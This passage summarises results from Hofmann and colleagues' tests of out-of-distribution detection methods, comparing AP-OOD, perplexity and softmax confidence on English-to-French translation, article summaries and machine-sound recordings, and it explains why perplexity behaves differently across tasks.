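All the methods performed poorly on English-to-French translation. AP-OOD did best, using the vectors of the model's output, but still accepted 70.4% of unknown texts on average. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's translation is under the model's own probabilities and uses no distance, came next at 77.1%. On summaries, perplexity had been among the worst methods, accepting 63.2% against 16.3% for AP-OOD on the same kind of vectors. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this difference to ambiguity. A sentence has few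 good translations, so high perplexity probably means the text is unfamiliar, whereas an article has many good summaries, so perplexity can be high even for a familiar article.

In their last test, Hofmann and colleagues trained a network to recognise seven machines from recordings, which it did with 97.6% accuracy, and used eight other machines as unknowns. AP-OOD accepted 22.4% of the unknown recordings, and softmax confidence accepted 36.4%. Hofmann and colleagues caution that results on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, because most of the unfamiliar inputs that could plausibly occur remain untested.
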